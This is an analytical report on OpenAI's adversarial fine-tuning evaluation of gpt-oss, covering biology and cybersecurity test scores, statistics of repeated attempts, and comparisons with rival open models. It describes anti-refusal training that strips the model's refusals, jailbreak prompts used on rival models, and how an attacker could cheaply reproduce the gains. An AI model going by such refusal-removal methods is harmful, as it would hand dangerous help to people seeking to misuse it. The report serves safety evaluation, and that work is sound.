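Gryphon Free Response is the only one of the four internal tests with questions explicitly about biological threats. The questions cover the same five stages and require long written answers. OpenAI and Gryphon wrote a detailed rubric for each question, and OpenAI used a version of its o1-preview model from before safety training to grade the answers. A biosecurity expert checked the grader's judgements, and OpenAI adjusted the rubrics and the grader in response.

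The original gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused. After anti-refusal training alone, it scored 62.5%, so nearly all of this ability was already in the weights that OpenAI was about to publish.

Other models also refused these questions. To get answers from the rival open models, OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and sampled repeatedly. Comparing models without such steps can be very misleading, because refusals lower a model's score. In a later assessment of a pre-release model, SecureBio found that two other models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets, so their raw scores would have understated their ability. On the questions they did answer, both scored higher than the new model.

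The fully tuned gpt-oss scored more than three times the expert baseline of about 20%, but that comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. OpenAI called the baseline approximate and did not describe the experts or say how long they had to answer. Detailed rubrics also favor long answers that touch on many points, which language models produce in seconds and busy specialists may not. Every model that answered, including the rival open ones, scored above 60%, so the test can show that a model writes competently about the subject but no longer does much to distinguish capable models.

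The *GPT-4o System Card* describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI used similar questions to measure more directly how much a model helps people. Experts and novices answered with the internet alone, with GPT-4o, or with a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. gpt-oss answered alone, so its score measures what it can write, and readers have to infer how much a novice could do with the answers.

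### A virology test in several versions

OpenAI normally runs a fifth biology test, on troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio supplies the questions and has revised them, and OpenAI reported on more than one version for gpt-oss:

- **350 questions.** This is the set in the main part of the model card. The average human score was 40%, every model scored above it, and o3 scored highest.
- **322 questions.** This is the final version of SecureBio's test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). After reviewers had pointed out that its version was out of date, OpenAI ran the new one as well.
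- **101 questions.** This is the part of VCT that can be answered without looking at images. Wallace and colleagues used it in the paper because gpt-oss cannot process images.

The average human expert scored 22% on the full VCT. OpenAI did not explain why this is so much lower than the earlier 40%. Part of the drop may be because the newer test can have several right options and the candidate must select all of them, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Neither figure is a proper baseline for the 101 text questions, since both come from sets that include images. The statement that every model beat the human average is therefore only a rough comparison of gpt-oss with virologists.

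In the model card, OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss's inability to see images limits its usefulness in a laboratory, where people often need to interpret what is on a plate or under a microscope. This does limit the model on its own, but a user could get around some of it by describing an image in words or having another model describe it. OpenAI did not test either approach.

### How much came from compliance, browsing and biology training

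The scores of the intermediate versions show how much each change added. On the Gryphon questions, compliance added 62.5 points, the browser 4.4 and the specialist biology data 4.6, for a total gain of 71.5. On Tacit Knowledge, compliance made no real difference, the browser added 8.4 points and the biology data added 0.3.

Scores on the two protocol tests changed little. On TroubleshootingBench, each stage added about one point, or half a question. On ProtocolQA, the score fell four points after anti-refusal training. The drop may be noise, or the extra training may have slightly damaged skills that refusals had never blocked. The fully tuned version finished 1.7 points above the original, a difference of about two questions out of 108. The specialist data, which included the synthetic set of faulty protocols, added 2.6 points over the browsing version.

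Wallace and colleagues similarly wrote, when explaining why their cybersecurity training achieved so little, that most of the biology model's improvement came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Neither is hard to get, since many people have removed refusals from open models and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. An attacker with fairly modest means could therefore reproduce most of the gain that OpenAI measured, without its private specialist data sets.

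The largest gain from the specialist data was on the Gryphon questions. The training data included a brainstorming set that OpenAI had also made with Gryphon. The model may have become more knowledgeable, or it may have learned to give the kind of answer that Gryphon's rubrics reward. OpenAI's four internal tests cannot show which explanation is right.

The order of the stages also affects how much of the gain is attributed to each. OpenAI added the browser before the biology data, so any fact the model could have learned from either source counts toward the browser's share. If OpenAI had trained a version on the biology data without a browser, the data might have looked more valuable. The browsing stage may also combine two effects, access to the web and practice at using it. The split is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to how much each part contributed.

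### SecureBio's tests

Four tests from SecureBio checked the model on material that OpenAI did not write. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens selected by experts. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. Questions in both tests can have several correct options. World-class Biology (WCB) has 70 open questions, graded with rubrics, on niche subjects that only a few specialists know well. Many of them require predicting a result from rare knowledge. The fourth test was the text-only part of VCT.

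Across all four tests, Wallace and colleagues found that the fully tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. For the browsing version of R1-0528 they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that its maker had implied was built on R1, so they could not be sure which model it ran. The table gives the scores on three of the tests, again from the automated summary of the paper, and the last row is a simple average.

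| Test | gpt-oss, anti-refusal | gpt-oss, anti-refusal and browsing | gpt-oss, fully tuned | o3 | R1 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| MBCT | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| WCB | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Average of these three | 46.2 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

gpt-oss and o3 had similar averages because their different strengths offset each other. gpt-oss scored nearly five points higher on pathogens, and o3 scored seven points higher on WCB, which tests rare expert knowledge.

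The specialist biology data did not help on these tests. The version with only anti-refusal training and a browser averaged 50.8%, and the fully tuned version averaged 50.1%. The difference is too small to show that the data did harm, but there was no gain like the 4.6 points on the Gryphon questions. This makes it more likely that the data taught the model something about OpenAI's own tests and less likely that it added much general ability. If so, the training made the model look slightly more dangerous on the internal tests than it was. The results also don't show whether better data could have done more.

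OpenAI gave a less flattering account in the gpt-oss model card, reporting that SecureBio had found the fine-tuned model generally better than R1-0528, which had not been fine-tuned, but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both accounts can be true, because SecureBio also set long-form design problems, gave the model multi-step tasks to carry out with tools, and had specialists question it by hand, in addition to running the four tests. A model can match o3 on exam questions and still be less reliable on long tasks or give shallower advice in conversation.

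The broader finding is probably more informative for estimating real misuse, since an attacker would need sustained help more than isolated answers. It is also harder to check, because OpenAI published scores for the knowledge tests but only this short summary of the rest. OpenAI did not report how large the gap to o3 was or on which tasks gpt-oss fell behind.

SecureBio still uses these tests. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on WCB, 20 percentage points above the fully tuned gpt-oss, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It also scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Previous OpenAI models had done the same, so this result is not very informative unless the model can also do the practical troubleshooting.

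### Did it matter that gpt-oss had seen less biology?

OpenAI removed hazardous documents from the pre-training text with a filter it had developed for GPT-4o, and it also cut several biology-related data sets to about half their usual share. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this cut in a side experiment. If the cut had made the model much weaker in biology, an attacker might be able to restore the lost ability by training on ordinary biology texts, an easy improvement that the study's fine-tuning would have missed.

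Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut as it had for gpt-oss. The two models perform about equally on general benchmarks such as GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, then ran the biology tests on both models and found similar scores. They concluded that cutting the data had not brought "easy wins" for safety, and that attackers might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

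This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the cut. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, once with all the biology data and once with half, and change nothing else. gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and OpenAI has not published what else differs between them. In the model card, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly without a browser on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while o4-mini answered 23.4%. gpt-oss thus kept up in biology despite its lower score on general facts. The cut may have had no effect, or the biology tests may depend more on reasoning than on recall and would not have revealed an effect.

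Halving the number of documents on a subject is also a mild measure. If a hundred documents explain a technique, about fifty remain, and a large model can probably learn it from those. The result therefore doesn't show that removing a subject completely would be useless.

The study also did not test what an attacker could gain by restoring the documents that the GPT-4o filter removed, which are presumably the more dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues listed this as a limitation and wrote that adding those documents back might produce further gains beyond what RL achieved. OpenAI did not disclose how much text the filter removed, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the test left out.

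### Letting the model vote

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether using more computation when answering would raise the scores. They used majority voting, which they called consensus@k, where the model answers a question k times independently and its most common answer counts. More votes did not improve the score on the Tacit Knowledge test, and they took this as a sign that voting was not an effective way to draw out more of the model's ability.

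Voting helps only when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the model gets a two-option question right 60% of the time, the majority of three votes is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and the majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower the chance to 35% and eleven lower it to 25%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average stays at 50% however many votes there are. With very many votes, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

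A flat curve could mean that the model gave nearly the same answer every time, or that gains on some questions offset losses on others. Either way, most of the remaining errors are on questions where the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, so asking it again will not correct them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that careless slips were not lowering the Tacit Knowledge score.

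It is weaker evidence about the other biology tests, for which Wallace and colleagues published no such plots. Voting requires fixed options, so OpenAI could not have applied the method directly to ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts. Someone with a failed experiment would also have little reason to take a vote, because they could ask for ten possible causes and try them one after another, and only one would have to be right. A better measure of that use is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI plotted pass@k for its cybersecurity challenges but not for the two protocol tests.

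## How the cybersecurity model was tested and what it scored

OpenAI tested its cybersecurity model on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which require breaking into a single prepared system, and on cyber ranges, which require carrying out an attack through several linked steps in an emulated network. Fine-tuning made little difference on either. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the hardest CTFs, but the difference could be due to chance, and no version of gpt-oss completed a range without help.

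The model worked alone in both tests. Wallace and colleagues argued that a coding assistant would not be enough for the advanced groups they had in mind. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what a skilled hacker could do with gpt-oss as an assistant, although many attackers would probably start by using it that way.

OpenAI's researchers expected a security professional to solve every range and most of the CTFs, but they did not measure human performance. Their only baseline was o3. They used its ordinary version because it refused just 0.7% of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity, whereas METR (2025) described it as close to the threshold in biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had only matched o3, OpenAI would therefore have had a wider safety margin in cybersecurity than in biology.

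### The capture-the-flag challenges

In the model card, OpenAI described a test set of more than 100 public challenges. An OpenAI security expert classified each as high-school, collegiate or professional level. Every collegiate and professional challenge requires at least two linked exploitation steps, and copying a textbook example is not enough to solve it.

OpenAI reported the fine-tuned model's score only on the professional challenges, because the model had trained on the high-school and collegiate ones and might have solved them from memory. The model card omits high-school results for every model because those challenges had become too easy to be informative about risk. On the collegiate set, o3 scored highest and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b came second.

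Cybench is less suitable as a final test because OpenAI used it to decide when to stop training. When a team keeps the version of a model that scores best on a set of puzzles, part of that version's lead on those puzzles is luck. OpenAI did not use the professional challenges this way, so they were the fairer measure.

OpenAI blocked the model's browser from pages with published solutions, but as with any public test, gpt-oss may already have read some solutions in pre-training. If it did, its score overstates its skill. That error would be on the cautious side, because OpenAI was trying to show that the model is not too dangerous.

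OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The four extra attempts make the estimate steadier, because the usual calculation averages over all 1,820 possible groups of 12. If the model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, that success appears in three-quarters of the groups, so the challenge counts as 75% solved. With two successes it counts as 95% solved, and with five or more as fully solved. A model can therefore score well on pass@12 even if it usually fails, which is reasonable in a worst-case study because an attacker can also try again.

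On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their training appeared to improve the score slightly, but the new score was within the original model's confidence interval. According to the paper's text, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, while a figure caption also allows for ties and the model card calls the results comparable. These descriptions differ mostly in emphasis. There were just over 100 challenges across all levels, so three points probably amount to a few challenges at most.

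The study's reported 95% confidence intervals are actually 90% intervals. To calculate them, the researchers repeatedly redrew attempts at random from those recorded for each challenge, allowing repeats, and recalculated pass@12 each time. They then took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, which leaves out 5% at each end. A true 95% interval would run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile and, for a roughly bell-shaped spread, would be about a fifth wider. This correction makes it even harder to tell the training gain from chance and makes o3's lead less certain.

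The method has two other limitations. Redrawing attempts with repeats often misses a rare success. If the model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts, the redrawn scores for it average 54%, not 75%, so the intervals are biased low. The researchers warned that the intervals could be skewed. The method also uses the same challenges every time, so it does not account for how much the score would change with different challenges. With a set this small, that could easily matter more than chance variation between attempts.

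### The cyber ranges

A CTF has one prepared weakness or a short chain of them, and the player knows there is a flag to find. In a range, the model gets an abstract goal and must plan how to reach it, find the weaknesses and combine them. OpenAI used five:

- attacking an online shop that runs on several machines (medium difficulty)
- gaining higher privileges in a small network (easy)
- setting up remote control of an isolated machine (easy)
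- getting from a faulty web server to a protected machine in a cloud network (easy)
- combining a series of simpler weaknesses in a mostly fixed order (easy)

An easy cyber range requires either deep skill in one technique or basic skill in many, while the medium one requires both deep skill and a substantial chain of actions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that even the medium range is simpler than a real company's network.

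OpenAI tested each range with three levels of help. The model always received the goal and a login key, along with either nothing else, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. The main measure was pass@12 without help. Every model scored 0% on it, so OpenAI added pass@1 (the success rate of a single attempt) with the rough plan.

The two documents differ on whether the rough plan was enough. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints led to some successes. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". Neither document resolves the discrepancy. Wallace and colleagues may have counted the partial code as a hint, or the results may come from different runs. The difference matters because a model that can follow someone else's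 plan could help an attacker who has one but lacks the skill to carry it out.

The unaided result is clearer, although 30 failures do not prove that a model has no chance. Assuming OpenAI ran 30 trials per range, a model with a 9.5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 30 about one time in twenty, yet it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts 70% of the time. So gpt-oss may have had a modest chance on one of the ranges and been unlucky, but it is very unlikely to have had that chance on all five.

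Because every model scored zero, the ranges could not show whether gpt-oss was better or worse than o3, or whether the training had helped. A model that gets through four steps of an attack and fails at the fifth scores the same as one that fails at the start. Wallace and colleagues did not consider good results on these tests a guarantee that a model has reached High, but they took poor results as a strong sign that it lacks skills needed to carry out attacks on its own. That is a fair reading of five zeros, particularly since four of the ranges were easy. The zeros are weaker evidence about the part of the High definition that covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because a model could be good at that without being able to work its way through a network.

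GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month as gpt-oss, also failed every range unaided, according to its system card. XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated security testing, quoted that result and objected that better software around the model could provide the missing aid. Newer models have done much better on other, longer ranges. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

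### Why the training helped so little

Most of the biology model's improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. In cybersecurity, the original gpt-oss never refused a test task, so the anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. This is probably because capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are legitimate exercises that students and professionals do for practice. The model might have refused a request to attack a named hospital.

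The browser did not help much either. Wallace and colleagues used another model to classify the attempts. The fine-tuned model had been trained with the browser, but 74% of the time it did not try to use it. Browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. If both figures refer to all attempts, the browser helped in about 15% of the attempts in which the model used it, perhaps partly because OpenAI had blocked pages with published solutions, which were the most likely to help.

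Most of the failures the researchers observed came from weaknesses in agentic skill, the general ability to work through a long task with tools, and had little to do with security. The model misunderstood how long its tools could run before they timed out, wasted time on slow commands, and formatted some tool requests incorrectly. Sometimes it dropped a promising approach too early, or gave up and guessed the flag. In the ranges, it used the hints too little. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security puzzles added little to the broad training gpt-oss had already had.

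The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report how often each kind of failure occurred. A training run that was too small or badly designed could have produced the same small gain, and the model would probably still have made these mistakes. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to show that more challenges or longer training did not help, and it published no such comparison for cybersecurity. The model card describes the CTF scores as likely lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

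Later models provide some indirect support for the agentic explanation. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The newer model is built for long programming tasks, which require much the same persistence and tool use that gpt-oss lacked. It may also have had more security training, which could also explain the higher score. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying its safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

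If a lack of general skill held the model back, the finding is only partly reassuring. An attacker could not easily fix that by training on a few hundred CTFs. But anyone who improves gpt-oss as an agent for ordinary programming might unintentionally improve it at hacking too, and OpenAI did not test that route.

### Other attempts to raise the score

OpenAI also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions of o3's predecessor brought no improvement. Wallace and colleagues also tested a method they called internal best-of-k, in which gpt-oss proposes k possible commands before each step of the test and chooses the one it considers best. Unlike pass@k, this gives the model only one attempt at the challenge. Internal best-of-k raised the score only slightly. A likely reason is that the model has to recognise the best option itself, and if it underestimates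 how long a command will take, it may make the same error when it compares the proposals. OpenAI had added this experiment in response to the outside reviewers, but declined their suggestion to use similar methods on all its evaluations because it expected limited gains.

None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that none would bring gpt-oss up to o3's level. This does not fit easily with the model card, which puts the fine-tuned model only three points behind o3, a gap that a four-point gain would have closed. Both statements can be true if the researchers applied the methods to a weaker version of gpt-oss, or if the largest gain was below three points. In either case, nobody seems to have combined the best training with the best way of running the model, as a determined attacker would.

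### How many retries would it take?

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues plotted how the CTF score rose with the number of attempts and fitted a curve to estimate what would happen beyond the range they had measured. Their formula, which gives pass@k as a percentage, is:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^a))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and a describes how much each new attempt differs from the earlier ones. If a is 1, the attempts are independent, and the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. If a is below 1, the attempts tend to fail together, and k attempts give only the same chance of success as k^a independent ones. With a = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones.

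The researchers fitted this formula to the professional challenges and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They did not publish the values of p and a behind that number, but an example shows how much the estimate depends on them. Suppose p is 0.10. To reach 75%, the chance that every attempt fails must fall to 25%, so 0.9^(k^a) = 0.25. Taking logarithms gives k^a = ln 0.25 / ln 0.9, or about 13.16. If the attempts are independent (a = 1), the model needs about 13 attempts. If a is 0.5, it needs 13.16 squared, or about 173.

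| Value of a (with p = 0.10) | Score after 12 attempts | Attempts needed for 50% | Attempts needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 7 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 12 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43 | 173 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 111 | 628 |

The chance of success on one attempt is the same in every row. Only the tendency of attempts to fail together changes, and it raises the number of attempts needed to reach 75% from 13 to 628. With p at 0.10, OpenAI's figure of 367 would correspond to an a of about 0.44.

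Small errors in the measured scores can also change the estimate greatly. According to the model card, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge. Over that range, two curves that both give 30% after 12 attempts, one with a = 0.5 and the other with a = 0.4, differ by less than three points. Yet the first reaches 75% after about 180 attempts and the second after about 360. Wallace and colleagues warned that some of their confidence intervals were several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so their data might not be precise enough to tell such curves apart. The estimate of 367 attempts, which they called naive, is best read as probably in the hundreds.

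Even that depends on the shape of the formula, which always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The formula uses one p and one a for the whole set, but real challenges differ in difficulty, so it cannot separate challenges that take many attempts from those the model cannot solve at all. If gpt-oss could solve 40% of the challenges given enough attempts and had no chance on the rest, its score would level off at 40% and never reach 75%.

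The paper is also inconsistent about the target. The appendix uses 75%, while a figure caption refers to "our 50% professional human level performance", although the paper says elsewhere that OpenAI had no human baseline. The caption also says that reaching 50% would take hundreds of attempts, which does not match the fitted curve and better fits the 75% target. Under the formula, 75% always takes twice as many independent attempts as 50%, because 0.25 is 0.5 squared. If 75% takes 367 actual attempts, 50% takes at most 184, and only about 92 if a is 0.5. An attacker satisfied with solving half the challenges would therefore need considerably fewer than 367 attempts.

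Wallace and colleagues thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for well-funded groups working offline, such as those searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Nobody is watching offline, and the attacker pays only for computing. They expected the need for so many attempts to deter anyone who wants to remain unnoticed on live systems, because failed attempts can alert the defenders.

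The distinction is sensible, but it makes the estimate less reassuring about part of the definition of High. Finding vulnerabilities is largely offline work, limited mainly by money and the ability to recognise success. Success is easy to recognise in a CTF, but someone searching real software would have to pick out a genuine vulnerability from hundreds of mistaken reports, which takes skill or a reliable automatic check. On live systems, the deterrent is strongest for attackers who want one particular target, since criminals who don't mind whom they attack can move on after a failure.

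## Whether gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether people could do more harm with gpt-oss than with the open models they could already download. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can't meaningfully intervene after releasing the weights. They didn't explain why this follows, and it isn't obvious, since an irreversible release seems to call for more attention to absolute risk. The best argument for their view is probably that nobody can recall the rival models either, so whatever people can do with those models will stay possible whether or not OpenAI releases its own.

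OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do in biology, because that was where gpt-oss had shown the greatest capability. Wallace and colleagues set out to answer the same question for cybersecurity, but the only other model they reported results for there was o3, which is closed. They concluded that the marginal risk of the release was small. For cybersecurity, they had no scores from rival open models to support this and relied on the finding that every model they had tested was well below the High capability level.

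### The rival models and their scores

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, three open models from Chinese companies. It did not maliciously fine-tune these three models. On its own biology tests, it also gave them no web browser and used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals.

Perplexity Deep Research stood in for R1 with browsing on SecureBio's tests. The evidence that it ran on R1 dates from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 came out in May, so it may have used an older version. Perplexity may also have fine-tuned the model for browsing. If so, it was the only competing system adapted in a way even loosely similar to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

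The table gives percentage scores on OpenAI's four internal tests. They come from the same automated summary of the conference paper as the earlier biology scores, so small differences may not be reliable.

| Test | gpt-oss, released, no browsing | gpt-oss, fully tuned | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
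| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 (refused) | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

### Fine-tuned gpt-oss against untuned rivals

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA. Two of the three rivals scored higher on the Gryphon questions, but the researchers considered all the differences within noise. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where they reported that both the fine-tuned and original gpt-oss did statistically significantly better than the rivals.

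The fine-tuned model's lead over R1 amounts to about four of the 52 questions, and the original model's lead to two or three. If each model answered every question once and the results were independent, the standard error of the difference between the fine-tuned model and R1 would be about 8 points, more than the 7.3-point lead. Repeated attempts and a question-by-question comparison would reduce the error, and the researchers may have used both. Even so, the finding is probably more reliable for these 52 questions than for laboratory troubleshooting in general.

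In the scores from Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned gpt-oss leads by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points on three of SecureBio's four tests, which fits the reported lead of 3 to 5 points over R1 with browsing. On the fourth, a text-only virology test, it scored 36.4% and the R1 stand-in scored 44.8%. Including that test reduces the average lead to about one point.

On the virology test, a version of gpt-oss with only anti-refusal training scored 42.2%, so the later training and browsing seem to have lowered the score. A worst-case study should give the attacker the best version for each task. With those versions, gpt-oss leads the R1 stand-in by an average of three points across the four tests.

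The unequal treatment favours gpt-oss in all these comparisons except possibly the ones with Perplexity's product. gpt-oss had biology training and a browser, and the rivals had neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities, but argued that this made their conclusion less likely to be wrong. A rival that matches gpt-oss despite these disadvantages is at least as capable on that test.

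This is a good argument about Tacit Knowledge and the Gryphon questions. It does not explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench, which could come from a better model, the extra training or both. The comparison also cannot show how dangerous the other models would become if somebody fine-tuned them.

### Released gpt-oss against the same rivals

Wallace and colleagues also compared the other open models with gpt-oss as released, without browsing, which they called the most analogous condition. On most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near gpt-oss's score. Kimi K2 beat gpt-oss by more than six points on Tacit Knowledge. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss led R1 by about three questions out of 108.

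gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them, whereas OpenAI had jailbroken the rival models. This difference makes the release look like less of an advance than it was. Correcting for it doesn't change the order, since the anti-refusal version scored 62.5% without a browser and all three rivals scored higher. Testing without a browser is a further handicap, because anyone who downloads the model can add one.

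The two comparisons are easy to mix up, partly because OpenAI's documents describe both in similar words. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI wrote that on most tests an existing open model, in its default form, comes near the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. That is a stronger claim than the one about the released model. It holds on Tacit Knowledge and the Gryphon questions, and arguably on ProtocolQA, where R1 was about five questions behind, but not on TroubleshootingBench.

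A comparison of untuned models also can't show which one would gain more from fine-tuning. Two models with equal scores before fine-tuning may score very differently afterward, and the attacker in OpenAI's threat model cares about the later score.

### What a like-for-like test would need

Let D be the difference between gpt-oss and a rival after both have had the same malicious fine-tuning, including the browser. Let g be the number of points gpt-oss gains from that treatment, and r the number the rival would gain. The two published comparisons then measure:

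- fine-tuned gpt-oss minus untuned rival = D + r
- untuned gpt-oss minus untuned rival = D − g + r

Comparing fine-tuned gpt-oss with a rival open model that hasn't been fine-tuned overstates the lead gpt-oss would have if both were fine-tuned, by whatever the rival would have gained. Comparing the two models as released gives that lead correctly only if fine-tuning improves both equally, and understates it if gpt-oss gains more.

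OpenAI measured g but not r. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, which assumes that the best rival on each test would have gained as much from browsing and biology training as gpt-oss did. The estimate starts from the anti-refusal version of gpt-oss because the rivals' scores already include jailbreaks. Positive numbers show gpt-oss's lead in percentage points.

| Test | Best rival | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against untuned rival | Estimate with equal gains |
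|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Kimi K2 | +1.1 | −7.6 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Qwen3 Thinking | −5.3 | −14.3 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | R1-0528 | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | R1-0528 | +7.3 | +5.3 |

On this estimate, gpt-oss would be ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. The assumption of equal gains may not overstate the other models' performance. On SecureBio's four tests, R1 averaged 38.6% without browsing, and the Perplexity system used as a stand-in for R1 with browsing averaged 45.7%, about seven points higher. Browsing added only about two points to gpt-oss's score on the same tests. Some of the seven-point difference may come from Perplexity's search technology or a different underlying model, so it is only a rough guide to how much browsing would help R1.

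The estimate supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk beyond existing open models, but it is less reassuring about open models as a group. If fine-tuning improved Kimi K2 as much as it improved gpt-oss, Kimi K2 would score about 83% on Tacit Knowledge, above the experts' consensus score of 80%. Because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models, its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added and understated the danger from models already available.

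A proper test would give each comparison model the same anti-refusal training, browsing practice and biology data as gpt-oss, and the same browser with the same blocked pages. Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to do this for every model. Doing it for one would have helped a great deal, and R1 was the natural choice because it did best of the three on both protocol tests. An easier step would have been to give all three models the browser.

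Anyone running such a test would also have to decide what "the same" fine-tuning means, such as an equal budget or an equal number of training steps. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and gpt-oss-120b about 5 billion, so a given amount of training costs roughly seven times as much on R1. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore do far more training on gpt-oss. Giving both models the same number of training steps would hide this advantage.

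The difference in size also affects the hardware needed to run the models. Even if someone compressed R1's 671 billion parameters as tightly as OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss's, R1 would need five 80 GB GPUs. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, would need seven, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. So even if gpt-oss-120b only matched the larger models on a test, it could make that ability available to people who couldn't afford to run them.

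Wallace and colleagues recognised that marginal risk could depend on how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, but they judged it by test scores alone. They also mentioned hallucination, which could reduce the risk from gpt-oss. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions on SimpleQA, the test of short facts, incorrectly, and a novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong. OpenAI didn't publish the rival models' rates, so it is unclear whether hallucination makes gpt-oss less useful to an attacker than those models.

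### How two new models changed the answer

OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio also used R1 as its baseline, because it was the most capable open model at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment, and OpenAI added them to its internal tests. It concluded that these models were already capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

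The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 7.0 points higher than R1 on Tacit Knowledge, but only 1.1 points higher than Kimi K2, a newer model. On the Gryphon questions, R1 was already ahead of gpt-oss, and Qwen3, also newer, was further ahead. R1 remained the best rival on both protocol tests, so the newer models did not change the comparison there. Kimi K2 did particularly badly on ProtocolQA, scoring 15.4%.

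The evidence that the new models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, had caught up with gpt-oss therefore comes mostly from one multiple-choice test. The lead gpt-oss had at finding mistakes in protocols was unchanged. OpenAI's overall answer could still be right, since that lead was modest to begin with and the rivals were untuned. But the release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 supports that answer less than the model card suggests.

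No outside group published a check of the revised comparison. SecureBio had finished its analysis before the new models appeared, and Wallace and colleagues didn't run the new models on SecureBio's tests. METR reviewed the fine-tuning method but did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights.

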